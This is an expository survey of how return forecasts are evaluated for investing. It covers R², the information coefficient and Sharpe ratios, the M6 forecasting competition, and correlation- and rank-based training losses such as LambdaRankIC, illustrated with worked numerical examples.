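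One possible reason is that their models forecast volatility as well as the average return, and the MSE of the return forecasts doesn't measure how good the volatility forecasts are. Consider a market with an expected excess return of 0.6% every month and a volatility of 3% in calm months and 6% in turbulent ones, with equal numbers of each. An investor who always holds the same amount has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.44. If the investor can tell which months will be turbulent and holds a quarter as much in them, the ratio rises to 0.55. Both strategies use the same return forecast of 0.6% every month, so they have the same MSE.

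In 2024, Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou extended the argument by forecasting the US market's monthly return with thousands of random nonlinear transformations of a few standard predictors. In some cases they fitted the model to only 12 months of data. According to Salcher and colleagues, the work shows that a predictor can provide valuable timing signals without a positive out-of-sample R².

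This is mathematically possible because the R² depends on the scale of the forecasts and the Sharpe ratio doesn't. If forecasts and returns are normally distributed with means of zero and a correlation of $\rho$, an investor who takes positions in proportion to the forecasts has a Sharpe ratio per period of

$$SR = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}.$$

If forecasts have a monthly correlation of 0.10 with returns, the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.34 regardless of the forecasts' scale. The R² is 1% if the forecasts are correctly scaled and −8% if they are four times too large.

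However, a positive Sharpe ratio doesn't prove that a forecast with a negative R² contains useful information. With the round figures used earlier for a market index (a mean of 0.6% a month and a standard deviation of 4.5%), a model that predicts +5% every month has an R² of about −96% against the true average. An investor who follows it always holds the same amount of stocks and gets the market's own annual Sharpe ratio of 0.46, without any skill at timing. A fair test therefore has to compare the strategy with holding the market, for example by the appraisal ratio.

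Stefan Nagel raised a different objection in 2025. When a model has thousands of transformed predictors and only 12 months of data, its forecast is a weighted sum of those 12 returns,

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \sum_{s=1}^{12} w_s\, r_s,$$

where the weight $w_s$ is larger if the predictors in month $s$ had values similar to today's. Most of these predictors change slowly, so recent months usually look the most similar. Nagel argued that the forecast is therefore close to an average of the past year's returns that gives recent months more weight, which makes the strategy a form of momentum. The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile, so it takes smaller positions at such times. Nagel then applied the method to artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. It still produced a momentum strategy, which performed badly.

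If Nagel is right, the profits were real in the historical data, but they came from a rule built into the method, not one the model learned from the predictors. Kelly and Malamud have defended the approach. They argue that large models can approximate the true relationship more closely because they have more parameters, and that enough shrinkage can keep estimation errors under control. They also argue, in the work with Chen described earlier, that a low measured R² may reflect too little data to learn from, even when returns are quite predictable. That could explain why R² is a poor guide to what is predictable in principle, but it doesn't settle whether this strategy made money by learning or by following momentum.

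The R² also penalises a forecast when the market moves further than expected in the investor's favour. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* points out that its measure of portfolio returns does not. If the forecast is +1%, returns of +5% and −3% produce the same squared error, but an investor who bought the market makes 5% in the first case and loses 3% in the second.

### Forecasts with a known amount of foresight

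Nobody knows how much true skill a real forecasting model has, so Salcher and colleagues (2024) used artificial forecasts that contain a known share $q$ of the actual future return. They raised $q$ from 0 to 10% in steps of 0.2 percentage points and took the rest of each forecast from rolling averages of the past 12 to 240 months. They then used the forecasts to time the US market and to choose among US industry portfolios.

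Even a small share of the future return can be a great deal of foresight. If returns are independent and the rolling average covers $n$ months, the correlation between forecast and return is

$$\rho = \frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2/n}}.$$

The table applies this to a 12-month average, assuming normally distributed returns with a mean of zero. The R² is relative to a forecast of zero, the true mean, and the Sharpe ratio is for positions proportional to the forecast.

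| Share of future return | Correlation | R² | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | −6.2% | 0.12 |
| 2% | 0.07 | −4.0% | 0.24 |
| 4% | 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 12.3% | 1.17 |

The R² turns positive at a share of about 3.9%, which fits the 4% at which all of Salcher and colleagues' market forecasts at least matched the historical average. The correlation is already 0.14 at that share, so an investor who rejected every forecast with a negative R² would have discarded some useful ones.

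In the timing exercises on the US market, the Sharpe ratio rose with foresight, as in the table. For the industry portfolios, a mean-variance optimiser chose the positions by weighing expected returns against risk. Their Sharpe ratio improved at first as foresight increased, but eventually declined or fluctuated, whatever the number of industries. Average returns rose, but so did volatility, because the forecasts became more widely dispersed and the optimiser took extreme positions.

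An example with two similar assets shows how an optimiser can do this. Each has an expected return of 0.5% a month and a volatility of 5%, and their correlation is 0.8. The investor's risk aversion, $\lambda$, is 4.

| Forecasts | RMSE against true expected returns | Positions | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 0.5% | 0 | 28%, 28% | 0.37 |
| 1%, 1% | 0.5 points | 56%, 56% | 0.37 |
| 1%, 0% | 0.5 points | 278%, −222% | 0.12 |

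The second and third sets of forecasts have the same RMSE. With the second, the investor takes twice the intended risk but still holds the right mix of assets. With the third, two nearly identical assets have very different forecast returns, so the optimiser buys a huge amount of one and shorts a huge amount of the other.

For a mean-variance investor with forecasts $f$, true expected returns $\mu$ and a known covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (a table of the assets' variances and covariances), the expected loss from forecast errors is

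$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu).$$

This extends the earlier formula for a single stock. It is proportional to the ordinary squared error only if all the assets are uncorrelated and equally volatile. For the two similar assets, errors in opposite directions produce a loss nine times as large as errors of the same size in the same direction.

Salcher and colleagues note that when analysts use MSE-based measures to tune or select models, those measures often have a weak or even negative correlation with the Sharpe ratios of the resulting portfolios. To address this, they published a risk-adjusted error measure in the *Journal of Forecasting* in 2026. The measure becomes the RMSE under simplifying assumptions, and they examined how much each assumption reduces its ability to explain how far a portfolio falls short of the best attainable Sharpe ratio. They tested several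 well-known portfolio strategies, both in simulations with independent, normally distributed returns and in real data.

Any measure of this type is only as reliable as its estimate of risk. In the two-asset example, an error in the correlation would change the positions and how harmful each forecast error appears. A manager who ranks stocks and holds equal amounts of the top tenth would probably gain little from a measure designed for an optimiser.

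The Sharpe ratio also has a weakness as a measure of forecasts: it penalises uneven gains. An investor who knew every month's return in advance, and sized positions in proportion to it, would never have a losing month. Yet if returns were normally distributed with an average of zero, the annual Sharpe ratio would be only about 2.4. Betting the same amount every month on the same perfect forecasts would raise it to 4.6. This may account for some of the disappointing Sharpe ratios in the industry portfolios, since foresight made the positions vary more.

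### The M6 competition

Most of these studies apply trading rules to past data, but the M6 competition asked people to forecast and invest in real time. The contest, the sixth in a forecasting series organised by Spyros Makridakis, covered 50 US stocks and 50 international exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares. From March 2022, teams could submit new forecasts and portfolio positions every four weeks for 12 rounds. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) compared teams' forecasting and investment performance.

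For each asset, a team gave the probabilities that its return would fall in the bottom fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on up to the top. The organisers scored these probabilities with the ranked probability score (RPS),

$$RPS = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(Q_j-F_j)^2.$$

Here $F_j$ is the forecast probability that the asset lands in fifth $j$ or lower, and $Q_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and near misses score lower than distant ones. If a team assigns a 100% probability to an asset finishing in the top fifth, it scores 0 if that happens, 0.2 if the asset finishes one fifth lower and 0.8 if it finishes in the bottom fifth. Assigning 20% to every fifth gives an average score of 0.16, which was the forecasting benchmark.

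M6 also had an "information ratio", but it isn't the one that fund managers use. It has no benchmark return, and the risk-free rate is zero. The numerator is the total of the daily log returns $\ln(1+R_t)$ over the period, and the denominator is the standard deviation of one day's return:

$$IR_{M6} = \frac{\sum_t \ln(1+R_t)}{s_{day}}.$$

Makridakis and colleagues describe the published ratios as annualized, but their first-round figures show that the ratio is the total return divided by the daily standard deviation. The investment benchmark, an equal holding of all 100 assets, returned 4.4% over the four weeks with a daily standard deviation of 1.1%, and its ratio was 3.99. The whole competition had about 240 trading days, so dividing its ratios by √240, or 15.5, gives ordinary annual ratios. The benchmark's 0.453 becomes 0.03, the average team's −3.4 becomes −0.22, and 6.4, which was one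 standard deviation above that average, becomes 0.41.

Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark and 11 beat both. If beating one benchmark were unrelated to beating the other, 11 teams would still be expected to beat both. Makridakis and colleagues excluded teams that had copied the benchmark forecasts and found a correlation of 0.04 between the RPS and the M6 ratio among the remaining 138. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.21, so the data are consistent with no relationship or a weak one.

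Makridakis and colleagues report a much higher correlation, 0.7, among the top 20% of teams by combined rank, and take it as some evidence that the best all-round teams did well at both tasks. But selecting teams this way can itself create a correlation. If forecasting and investment ranks were unrelated, their correlation within the top 20% would be about −0.5, because a team that was mediocre at one task could get in only by excelling at the other. Since a lower RPS is better, this negative correlation between ranks would appear as a positive one between the RPS and the M6 ratio. Unless they reversed the sign of one score, the 0.7 may therefore reflect a trade-off between the two tasks.

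### Why the two M6 scores were so weakly related

Teams forecast how each asset would perform relative to the others, but their investment score depended on whether their portfolio made money. The benchmark portfolio lost 7.3% in its worst round and gained 11.0% in its best. A team that ranked the assets well but held only long positions could easily have lost money in a falling market.

A good RPS also doesn't require predicting which assets will rise. Suppose half the assets are volatile and half are calm. The volatile ones have probabilities of 30%, 17%, 6%, 17% and 30% of finishing in each fifth of the return ranking, from bottom to top, and the calm ones have probabilities of 10%, 23%, 34%, 23% and 10%. A team that knows this but can't predict direction can achieve an RPS of 0.154, which is 3.7% better than the forecasting benchmark. The 11 teams that beat both the forecasting and investment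 benchmarks improved on the forecasting benchmark by at most 2.2%.

Overconfidence worsens the RPS much as forecasts that are too large in scale worsen the MSE. Consider an asset with a 28% chance of finishing in the top fifth and chances of 22%, 20%, 16% and 14% of finishing in each lower fifth. A team that forecasts these probabilities can expect an RPS of 0.156, while one that puts 100% on the top fifth can expect 0.33, although both have good reason to buy the asset. The M6 teams tended to be overconfident. Even among the 38 that beat the benchmark, outcomes they gave a probability above 30% happened less often than they predicted.

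Many teams may not have based their portfolios on their forecasts, since the rules didn't require it. Makridakis and colleagues checked whether the 15 best investors had put more money into the assets they forecast more accurately, and found no evidence of it. They also found none for the best investors among teams whose positions matched their predicted ranks, or among teams that had said in a questionnaire that they would link their portfolios to their forecasts.

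Interest in the contest also faded. Of the 163 teams, only 26 submitted something new in every round, and 39 submitted only once. The organisers carried old submissions forward, so by the last round 42.5% of the entries they scored were more than six months old.

A year of returns is also too short to measure investment skill. If the portfolios are independent, luck alone gives a one-year information ratio a standard error of about 1 in annualized units. The standard deviation across M6 teams was lower, at 0.63, probably because many of their portfolios overlapped. If true skill had a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 with the forecast score, the score's correlation with one year's results would be only about 0.24.

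The prizes gave teams another reason to choose portfolios that their forecasts didn't justify. The $300,000 went mostly to the top three teams in each quarter and the top five over the whole competition, with separate awards for forecasting, investing and combined results. Teams gained nothing by finishing thirtieth instead of last. Suppose a team needs a ratio 1.2 above the average team's to win a prize. A sensible portfolio that resembles everyone else's might beat the average by 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives it a 1% chance of winning. An unusual portfolio with no expected advantage and a standard deviation of 1 has a 12% chance.

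It is hard to know how many teams reasoned this way, because overconfident teams would also choose unusual portfolios. Either way, the M6 result seems to be weak evidence about the value of accurate forecasts, and better evidence that people who submit both forecasts and portfolios often fail to connect them.

### Testing the information coefficient on 2,448 portfolio designs

Humzah Merchant and colleagues test the IC more directly in *Towards Financial World Modeling*. They trained neural networks in 18 ways to summarise recent prices, quotes and trading volumes for US stocks, then used the summaries to forecast returns about 15 minutes ahead. They tested every method on the same 32 months, drawn from 2008 to 2025, and trained the networks only on the six months before each test month. The average rank IC ranged from 0.0095 to 0.0311. An untrained network with random weights reached 0.0170,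 higher than six of the trained ones.

The comparison had to use the same months for every method. In a separate experiment with ten months and ten random starting points for training, the choice of month accounted for 97.2% of the variation in the return forecasts' IC. If two methods had been tested in different months, the difference in their ICs would have been mostly due to the months.

Merchant and colleagues then turned each method's forecasts into portfolios in 2,448 ways. The designs varied in which stocks were eligible, how many the portfolio held, how it weighted them, which risk model it used and how often it traded. They also varied in trading cost, which depends on the spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept. If the bid is $49.99 and the offer is $50.01, a buyer who pays the midpoint of $50.00 avoids the cost of the spread,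 while one who pays $50.01 bears the full cost.

The table's second column shows the correlation across the 18 methods between a method's IC and its average Sharpe ratio over all designs at that cost level. The third shows the same correlation calculated within each design, then averaged over designs. The last two show how much the choice of trading frequency or weighting changed the annual Sharpe ratio.

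| Share of spread paid | IC and average Sharpe | IC and Sharpe within one design | Effect of trading frequency | Effect of weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.49 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.41 | 11.9 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 17.2 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.29 | 24.7 | 5.5 |

The correlations in the second column are higher because averaging removes the quirks of individual designs. Here is an invented case with three models:

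| Model | IC | Sharpe, design one | Sharpe, design two | Average Sharpe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.02 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.03 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The correlation between the IC and the Sharpe ratio is 0.5 in each design but 1.0 for the average. An investor who uses design one should choose model B, even though model C has the higher IC. The 0.92 therefore supports using the IC to compare how much information forecasts contain, which was Merchant and colleagues' purpose. An investor choosing a model for a particular fund should pay more attention to the third column.

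Trading costs weaken the relationship between the IC and investment results because the IC doesn't include them. Suppose a model has an IC of 0.03 and the standard deviation of 15-minute returns across stocks is 0.3%. The top tenth of stocks should beat the bottom tenth by about 0.03%. If the bid-ask spread is 0.04% and the investor pays all of it, opening and closing both the long and short positions costs 0.08%, so the strategy loses about 0.05% per round of trades. It breaks even if the investor pays about 40% of the spread. A model with a slightly lower IC whose rankings change slowly could do better, since the investor could hold its positions for longer.

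Merchant and colleagues cite measured costs of 55% to 88% of the spread for orders sent to the market, so the realistic correlations are probably between the table's 50% and 100% rows. At these costs, the choice of how often to trade affected the Sharpe ratio far more than the choice of how to weight the stocks.

The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only 18 methods. Treating the methods as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.92, and −0.01 to 0.76 for the correlation of 0.46. Many of the methods share the same architecture and data, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

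### Comparing the evidence for errors and correlation

The studies measure different things, so comparing the correlation of 0.92 with Leitch and Tanner's very weak relationships doesn't show that the IC is the better measure. The evidence against error measures comes mainly from forecasts of interest rates and of the stock market as a whole, where an investor has to predict direction, while the evidence for the IC comes from ranking hundreds of stocks against each other over 15 minutes.

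Merchant and colleagues didn't test the MSE, so their results can't show how much better the IC is. Salcher and colleagues computed several measures for their artificial forecasts, including errors, correlations and the share of correct directions. But adding more of the future return to the forecasts improved all the measures together, so the experiment couldn't show which one best identifies a profitable model when they disagree. A better test would score models that differ in skill and scale on both the IC and the MSE, then trade them all by the same rules.

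Some of the IC's success also follows almost automatically from how the portfolios are built. Qian and Hua showed that when positions are proportional to risk-adjusted forecasts and trading is free, a portfolio's return is proportional to the IC. A high correlation under those conditions confirms that the portfolios worked as intended. The results with trading costs and fixed designs are more informative, and the IC does much less well in them. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variance in Sharpe ratio between models, and 0.29 for about 8%. Cenesizoglu and Timmermann found that forecast errors explain "only a small part" of the differences in value, and that description also fits the 8% figure.

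So even for an investor who needs only a ranking, the case for the IC depends on low trading costs. Neither the IC nor the MSE can replace a simulation of the actual portfolio with realistic costs.

Costs are likely to matter less at longer horizons, at least for large companies. In the earlier example with an IC of 0.03, the top tenth of stocks should beat the bottom tenth by about 1.05% over the forecast horizon. If the horizon is a month, replacing every position at a spread of 0.04% would cost only 0.08%. For very small companies with a spread of 1%, the same trades would cost 2%, almost twice the expected gain.

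## Training models on correlation instead of squared error

In most studies, researchers train a model of stock returns to minimize squared error, then judge it by its rank IC. Lin and colleagues argue that the loss, the quantity minimized in training, should match the measure investors care about. Several other groups now train models on correlations or rankings.

The mismatch wouldn't matter if a model could learn every stock's true expected return, since those forecasts would have the lowest expected MSE and also rank the stocks correctly. It matters when the model has to leave something out. Suppose each return is the sum of a market effect of +4% or −4% and a stock effect of +1% or −1%, and a simple model can use an input that reveals either effect but not both. The market input reduces the MSE by 16 and the stock input by 1, so training on squared error selects the market input. The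 model then gives every stock on a date the same forecast, which is useless for choosing stocks.

### Pearson correlation as a loss

Pearson correlation changes smoothly as a forecast changes, so a model can train on it directly. Training needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the measure changes when one forecast moves slightly. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *B2P-Corr*, derive it for large samples. For $n$ stocks on one date, it is

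$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial f_i} = \frac{1}{n\,s_f}\left(z_{y,i}-\rho\, z_{f,i}\right),$$

where $z_{y,i}$ and $z_{f,i}$ are the stock's standardized return and forecast. Suppose the correlation is 0.05 and a stock's forecast is two standard deviations above average. Training raises the forecast if the stock's return was more than 0.1 standard deviations above average, and lowers it otherwise.

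There is an easier way to get the same result. If the analyst standardizes both forecasts and returns on each date, then

$$MSE = 2-2\rho,$$

so minimizing the MSE maximizes the IC. Song, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Label Horizon Paradox*, trained ten types of neural network this way. Standardizing removes the market's overall movement and gives every date equal weight, so turbulent dates no longer dominate. Song and colleagues justify the choice by Grinold's law, but like the law, a loss based on the average correlation ignores variation in the IC over time.

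Chalvatzis combines the two approaches. The loss is the Huber loss minus 0.25 times the average correlation across stocks. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors but linear for large ones, so extreme returns have less influence.

The weight in a mixed loss is hard to choose. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* that the squared-error term can dominate training. As training widens the spread of the forecasts, the gradient of the correlation shrinks, and the correlation stops improving while the MSE keeps falling.

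For stock returns, the danger is probably the opposite. If returns have a standard deviation of 1 and calibrated forecasts have a standard deviation of $s_f$, the correlation's gradient is typically $1/(2s_f)$ times as large as the MSE's. The ratio is about 0.6 when $s_f$ is 0.9, as it might be for an easily predicted quantity, but 10 when $s_f$ is 0.05. A correlation weight that works well in another field may therefore be far too large for stocks.

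### Why rank correlation needs a workaround

Suppose a model gives three stocks scores of 2.9, 1.2 and 0.1. If the second score rises, the ranks and the rank IC stay the same until it passes 2.9, when the rank IC jumps. The gradient of the rank IC is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the model.

One solution is to replace ranks with "soft" ranks that change gradually, as Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) do in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*. With two stocks and a smoothing parameter of 1, if one stock's forecast is 0.4 higher, its soft rank is 1.3 and the other's is 1.7. Once the gap reaches 1, the soft ranks are exactly 1 and 2 and the gradient is zero again. More smoothing keeps the gradient nonzero over wider gaps, but it moves the soft ranks further from the true ones.

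### How LambdaRankIC works

Lin and colleagues adapted a different solution, LambdaRank, which Burges and colleagues published in 2006 for search engines. LambdaRank compares items in pairs. It raises the score of the item that should rank higher and lowers the score of the other, making larger changes when swapping the two would affect the quality of the ranking more.

LambdaRankIC measures that quality by the rank IC. If stocks $i$ and $j$ have predicted ranks $p_i$ and $p_j$ and true ranks $q_i$ and $q_j$, swapping their predicted ranks changes the rank IC by

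$$|\Delta IC| = \frac{12\,|p_i-p_j|\,|q_i-q_j|}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The formula is this simple because the rank IC depends on the predictions only through the sum of $p_i q_i$ over all stocks, and a swap changes just two terms of that sum. Here is an invented month with five stocks:

| Stock | Score | Predicted rank | Return | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | −2% | 4 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | +5% | 1 |
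| C | 0.3 | 3 | +3% | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 4 | +1% | 3 |
| E | −0.4 | 5 | −6% | 5 |

The rank IC is 0.4. Stocks A and C are two places apart in both rankings, so swapping them raises the rank IC by 12 × 2 × 2/120 = 0.4, to 0.8. Swapping A with B or with D would raise it by only 0.3.

The push for each pair is this change times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order. If stock $i$ had the higher return and the scores are $s_i$ and $s_j$, that probability is $1/(1+e^{s_i-s_j})$. For C and A, the probability is 0.65, so the push is 0.26. The pushes on A from its four pairs total −0.55. Those from the pairs with B, C and D are negative, and the one from the pair with E is small and positive.

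Lin and colleagues use these totals to train boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each new tree learns to predict the totals from the stocks' characteristics, and the algorithm adds a fraction of the tree's output to the scores. It then ranks the stocks again and calculates new pushes for the next tree.

Two older methods differ only in how they weight the pairs. Pairwise ranking weights every pair equally, so A's errors against B, C and D all count the same. The other method uses normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure of search results that gives the most weight to the top of the list. In a list of 500 stocks, swapping the first two has about 10,000 times the weight of swapping the last two, if the labels in each pair differ by the same amount. This suits a search engine, whose users rarely look far down the page, but a long-short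 investor also needs to know which stocks belong at the bottom.

Weighting by rank gaps also has a drawback. *Constructing long-short stock portfolio with a new listwise learn-to-rank algorithm* (2021) points out that stocks in the middle of the ranking have very similar returns. If the returns of 500 stocks are normally distributed, the difference in return between the 1st and the 51st is about seven times that between the 225th and the 275th, but LambdaRankIC weights the two equally because both pairs are 50 ranks apart. The 2021 paper's loss emphasizes both ends of the list.

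Lin and colleagues also prove that their loss is never smaller than 1 minus the rank IC, so a loss of zero would mean a perfect ranking. But the bound is loose. In the five-stock example, the loss is 3.1 and 1 minus the rank IC is 0.6, so a small reduction in the loss doesn't guarantee a higher rank IC.

### Results on US stocks

Lin and colleagues compared six methods on US stocks from 1964 to 2024, using 94 company characteristics to forecast the next month's return. They trained on ten years of data, used the next five to choose settings, tested on the following year, then moved all three periods forward a year. They weighted the stocks in the long-short portfolios by market value.

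| Method | Rank IC | Monthly ICIR | Monthly return | Monthly volatility | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.047 | 0.67 | 0.97% | 4.56% | 0.74 |
| Boosted trees, squared error | 0.042 | 0.46 | 1.25% | 6.21% | 0.70 |
| Neural network, squared error | 0.043 | 0.81 | 1.08% | 4.52% | 0.83 |
| Boosted trees, pairwise | 0.083 | 0.72 | 1.42% | 8.68% | 0.57 |
| Boosted trees, NDCG | 0.086 | 0.81 | 1.20% | 8.32% | 0.50 |
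| Boosted trees, LambdaRankIC | 0.115 | 1.03 | 2.22% | 8.31% | 0.92 |

LambdaRankIC had by far the highest rank IC, but its advantage in the portfolio was much smaller. Its rank IC was nearly three times that of the same kind of trees trained on squared error, while its Sharpe ratio was about a third higher. Its lead over the neural network in Sharpe ratio, 0.92 against 0.83, could easily be luck, since a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.15 even in a 46-year test.

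The pairwise and NDCG methods had about twice the rank IC of the regressions but lower Sharpe ratios, because their portfolios were much more volatile. This may be partly because ranks discard the size of returns. A volatile stock often has a poor return in a typical month and an occasional large gain, so a model trained on ranks may place it near the bottom even if its average return is respectable. The stocks that the three ranking methods shorted had a monthly volatility of about 10%, compared with 6% to 8% for those the regressions shorted. The portfolios also gave large companies more weight, while the rank IC weights every company equally.

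The LambdaRankIC profits came mostly from short selling. The shares it ranked in the bottom tenth lost 1.20% a month, while the bottom tenth for every regression made a small gain. But its top tenth earned 1.01% a month, less than the 1.17% to 1.37% for the regressions, so an investor who can't sell short would have gained little from the new loss function. Short sellers might also struggle to earn the reported returns, which are before trading costs and the cost of borrowing volatile shares.

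The methods also differed in more than their loss functions. The regressions were fitted to raw returns from all months together, while the ranking methods compared stocks only within the same month. Some of the improvement in rank IC may therefore come from ignoring the market's movements. A squared-error model can also ignore them if the analyst first standardizes each month's returns, but Lin and colleagues didn't test that simpler alternative.

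Their simulations suggest that noise matters too. They generated returns from 100 characteristics plus noise with occasional extreme values, and recorded the best rank IC that each method reached on the test data:

| Variance of signal relative to noise | LambdaRankIC | Squared error | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.670 |
| 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.647 | 0.517 |
| 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.248 | 0.238 |

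Squared error did better when the signal was strong, probably because the size of a return then contains useful information that its rank discards. Lin and colleagues point out that LambdaRankIC was still improving when they stopped training. With a weak signal, squared error started to overfit early and LambdaRankIC did better. Even in the simulation with the weakest signal, a perfect model would have an R² of about 9%, and real stock returns are noisier than that.

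### Independent comparisons

Kwiatkowski and Chudziak (2025), in *On Evaluating Loss Functions for Stock Ranking*, found much smaller differences. They trained one type of neural network with eight losses to rank 110 large US companies by their next-day return, and bought the top five each day. The rank IC was between 0.073 and 0.077 for every loss. The Sharpe ratio was 0.66 for squared error and up to 0.75 for a loss that requires the better stock in each pair to lead by a set margin. The loss with the highest rank IC had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.68.

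These results call for some caution. A daily rank IC of 0.075 with a standard deviation of 0.099 implies an annual ICIR of about 12, which is hard to believe for such heavily traded stocks. The difference in Sharpe ratios is also small for a test of a few years.

One study of momentum strategies had a more favourable result. *Leveraging LLMS for Top-Down Sector Allocation In Automated Trading* (2025) reports that Poh and colleagues found in 2020 that learning to rank roughly tripled the Sharpe ratio. Ranking losses therefore seem worth trying, but the benefit varies so much between studies that a fund would have to test them on its own stocks and portfolio rules.

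### Lost scale and noisy gradients

A model trained on ranks produces scores without usable units. *Explain then Rank* (2024), which studies search engines, notes that adding a constant to every score leaves the common ranking losses unchanged. An investor can't compare a LambdaRankIC score of 0.9 with the cost of a trade, because the score is not a forecast of a 0.9% return.

Including an error term in the loss doesn't guarantee well-scaled forecasts. When Chalvatzis averaged the forecasts of all twelve models, the calibration slopes ranged from about 0.12 to 0.25, depending on the horizon, all below the break-even slope of one half. At the 5-minute horizon, the R² works out to about −0.18%. The correlation term may not be the cause, because overfitting also makes forecasts too large in magnitude and Chalvatzis didn't train the same models without that term.

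After training, the forecaster can restore the scale by fitting a calibration slope to earlier data, or a more flexible curve that preserves the order of the scores. Such a curve leaves the rank IC unchanged but can alter the Pearson IC. Bai (2025), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, fits one with a neural network for video recommendations. Alternatively, the forecaster can add an error term to the training loss, but this can make the ranking worse, according to *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022).

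Another problem is that neural networks usually learn from a small random batch of data at a time. With squared error, the batch gradients average out to the gradient for the full data, but with correlation they are biased, and the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1 divided by the batch size. In a simulation with batches of four, *B2P-Corr* found a bias almost as large as the true gradient. Keeping running averages of the means, variances and covariance, instead of recalculating them from each batch, reduced it to 8%. Batches of two are useless because the correlation is then always +1 or −1, barring ties.

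Stock forecasters can mostly avoid this bias by putting all the stocks for a date in the same batch. Each of Chalvatzis's batches contains all the stocks at 16 forecast times. The gradients are still noisy because luck accounts for most of the IC on any one date.

### Training on a different horizon

A model can be trained on returns over a different period from the one the investor wants to forecast. Song and colleagues tested this on the CSI 500 index of mid-sized Chinese companies. They trained a separate network on returns over each number of minutes up to the target horizon, then measured each network's IC at the target horizon.

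For forecasts of the next day's return, training on the first part of the day worked best, and the IC fell as the training horizon approached the full day. For 30-minute forecasts, the full 30 minutes worked best. For 90-minute forecasts, the best training horizon was somewhere in between.

Their explanation is that prices absorb information quickly while noise keeps accumulating. Let $\alpha(\delta)$ be the share of the information that prices reflect after $\delta$ minutes. Leaving out a small constant for noise at very short horizons, the IC at the target is proportional to

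$$\frac{\alpha(\delta)}{\sqrt{\alpha(\delta)^2+K\delta}}.$$

The constant $K$ is larger when returns are noisier or the model has more inputs, and smaller when there is more training data. Suppose prices absorb the information at a steady rate over 30 minutes and $K$ is 1/30:

| Training horizon | Information in the price | IC as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One third | 50% |
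| 30 minutes | All | 71% |
| 240 minutes | All | 33% |

Extending the horizon past 30 minutes adds only noise. With unlimited training data, $K$ would be zero and the choice of horizon wouldn't matter. The model also assumes that the same characteristics predict returns at every horizon. If some information takes all day to affect prices, a network trained on the first half hour will miss it.

Training a network for every minute takes a lot of computation, so Song and colleagues developed a method that learns which horizon to use. It improved the IC for all ten types of network on three Chinese indexes between July 2024 and July 2025. For one standard network on the CSI 500, the IC rose from 0.085 to 0.103, while the Sharpe ratio of the top tenth of stocks rose only from 3.53 to 3.66 before costs. Simply training on the average of the standardized returns over all horizons achieved about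 two thirds of the IC improvement, with an IC of 0.097.

The next-day result also depends on when the investor can trade. Song and colleagues measure returns from the previous day's close and suggest that prices reflect most of the information as soon as the market opens. An investor who can't buy until after the open may miss much of the predicted return.

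## How practitioners use these measures

An investment firm usually starts evaluating a new signal by computing the signal's IC. The IC doesn't show how long the forecasts stay useful, which stocks the gains come from, how much trading the signal requires, or whether the firm already has a similar one, so analysts check each of these before they simulate a portfolio.

### IC by date and by horizon

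Plotting the IC for each date can reveal a problem that the average hides. For example, a signal with an average monthly IC of 0.03 over ten years may have averaged 0.06 in the first five years and zero in the last five, perhaps because other investors found it.

A signal that still works may be too short-lived to trade, so the analyst next computes its IC at successive horizons. Practitioners call the result IC decay. One version correlates today's scores with the returns of each later month separately, and another uses the total return from today to the end of that month. If monthly returns are independent and equally volatile, the two are related by

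$$IC_{1\text{ to }h} = \frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_{k=1}^{h} IC_k,$$

where $IC_k$ is the IC for month $k$ alone. Here are two invented signals. The fast one has ICs of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 in its first three months and zero after that, while the slow one has an IC of 0.02 in every month.

| Horizon | Fast, that month alone | Fast, whole period | Slow, that month alone | Slow, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
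| 1 month | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 3 months | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0.029 | 0.02 | 0.049 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.069 |

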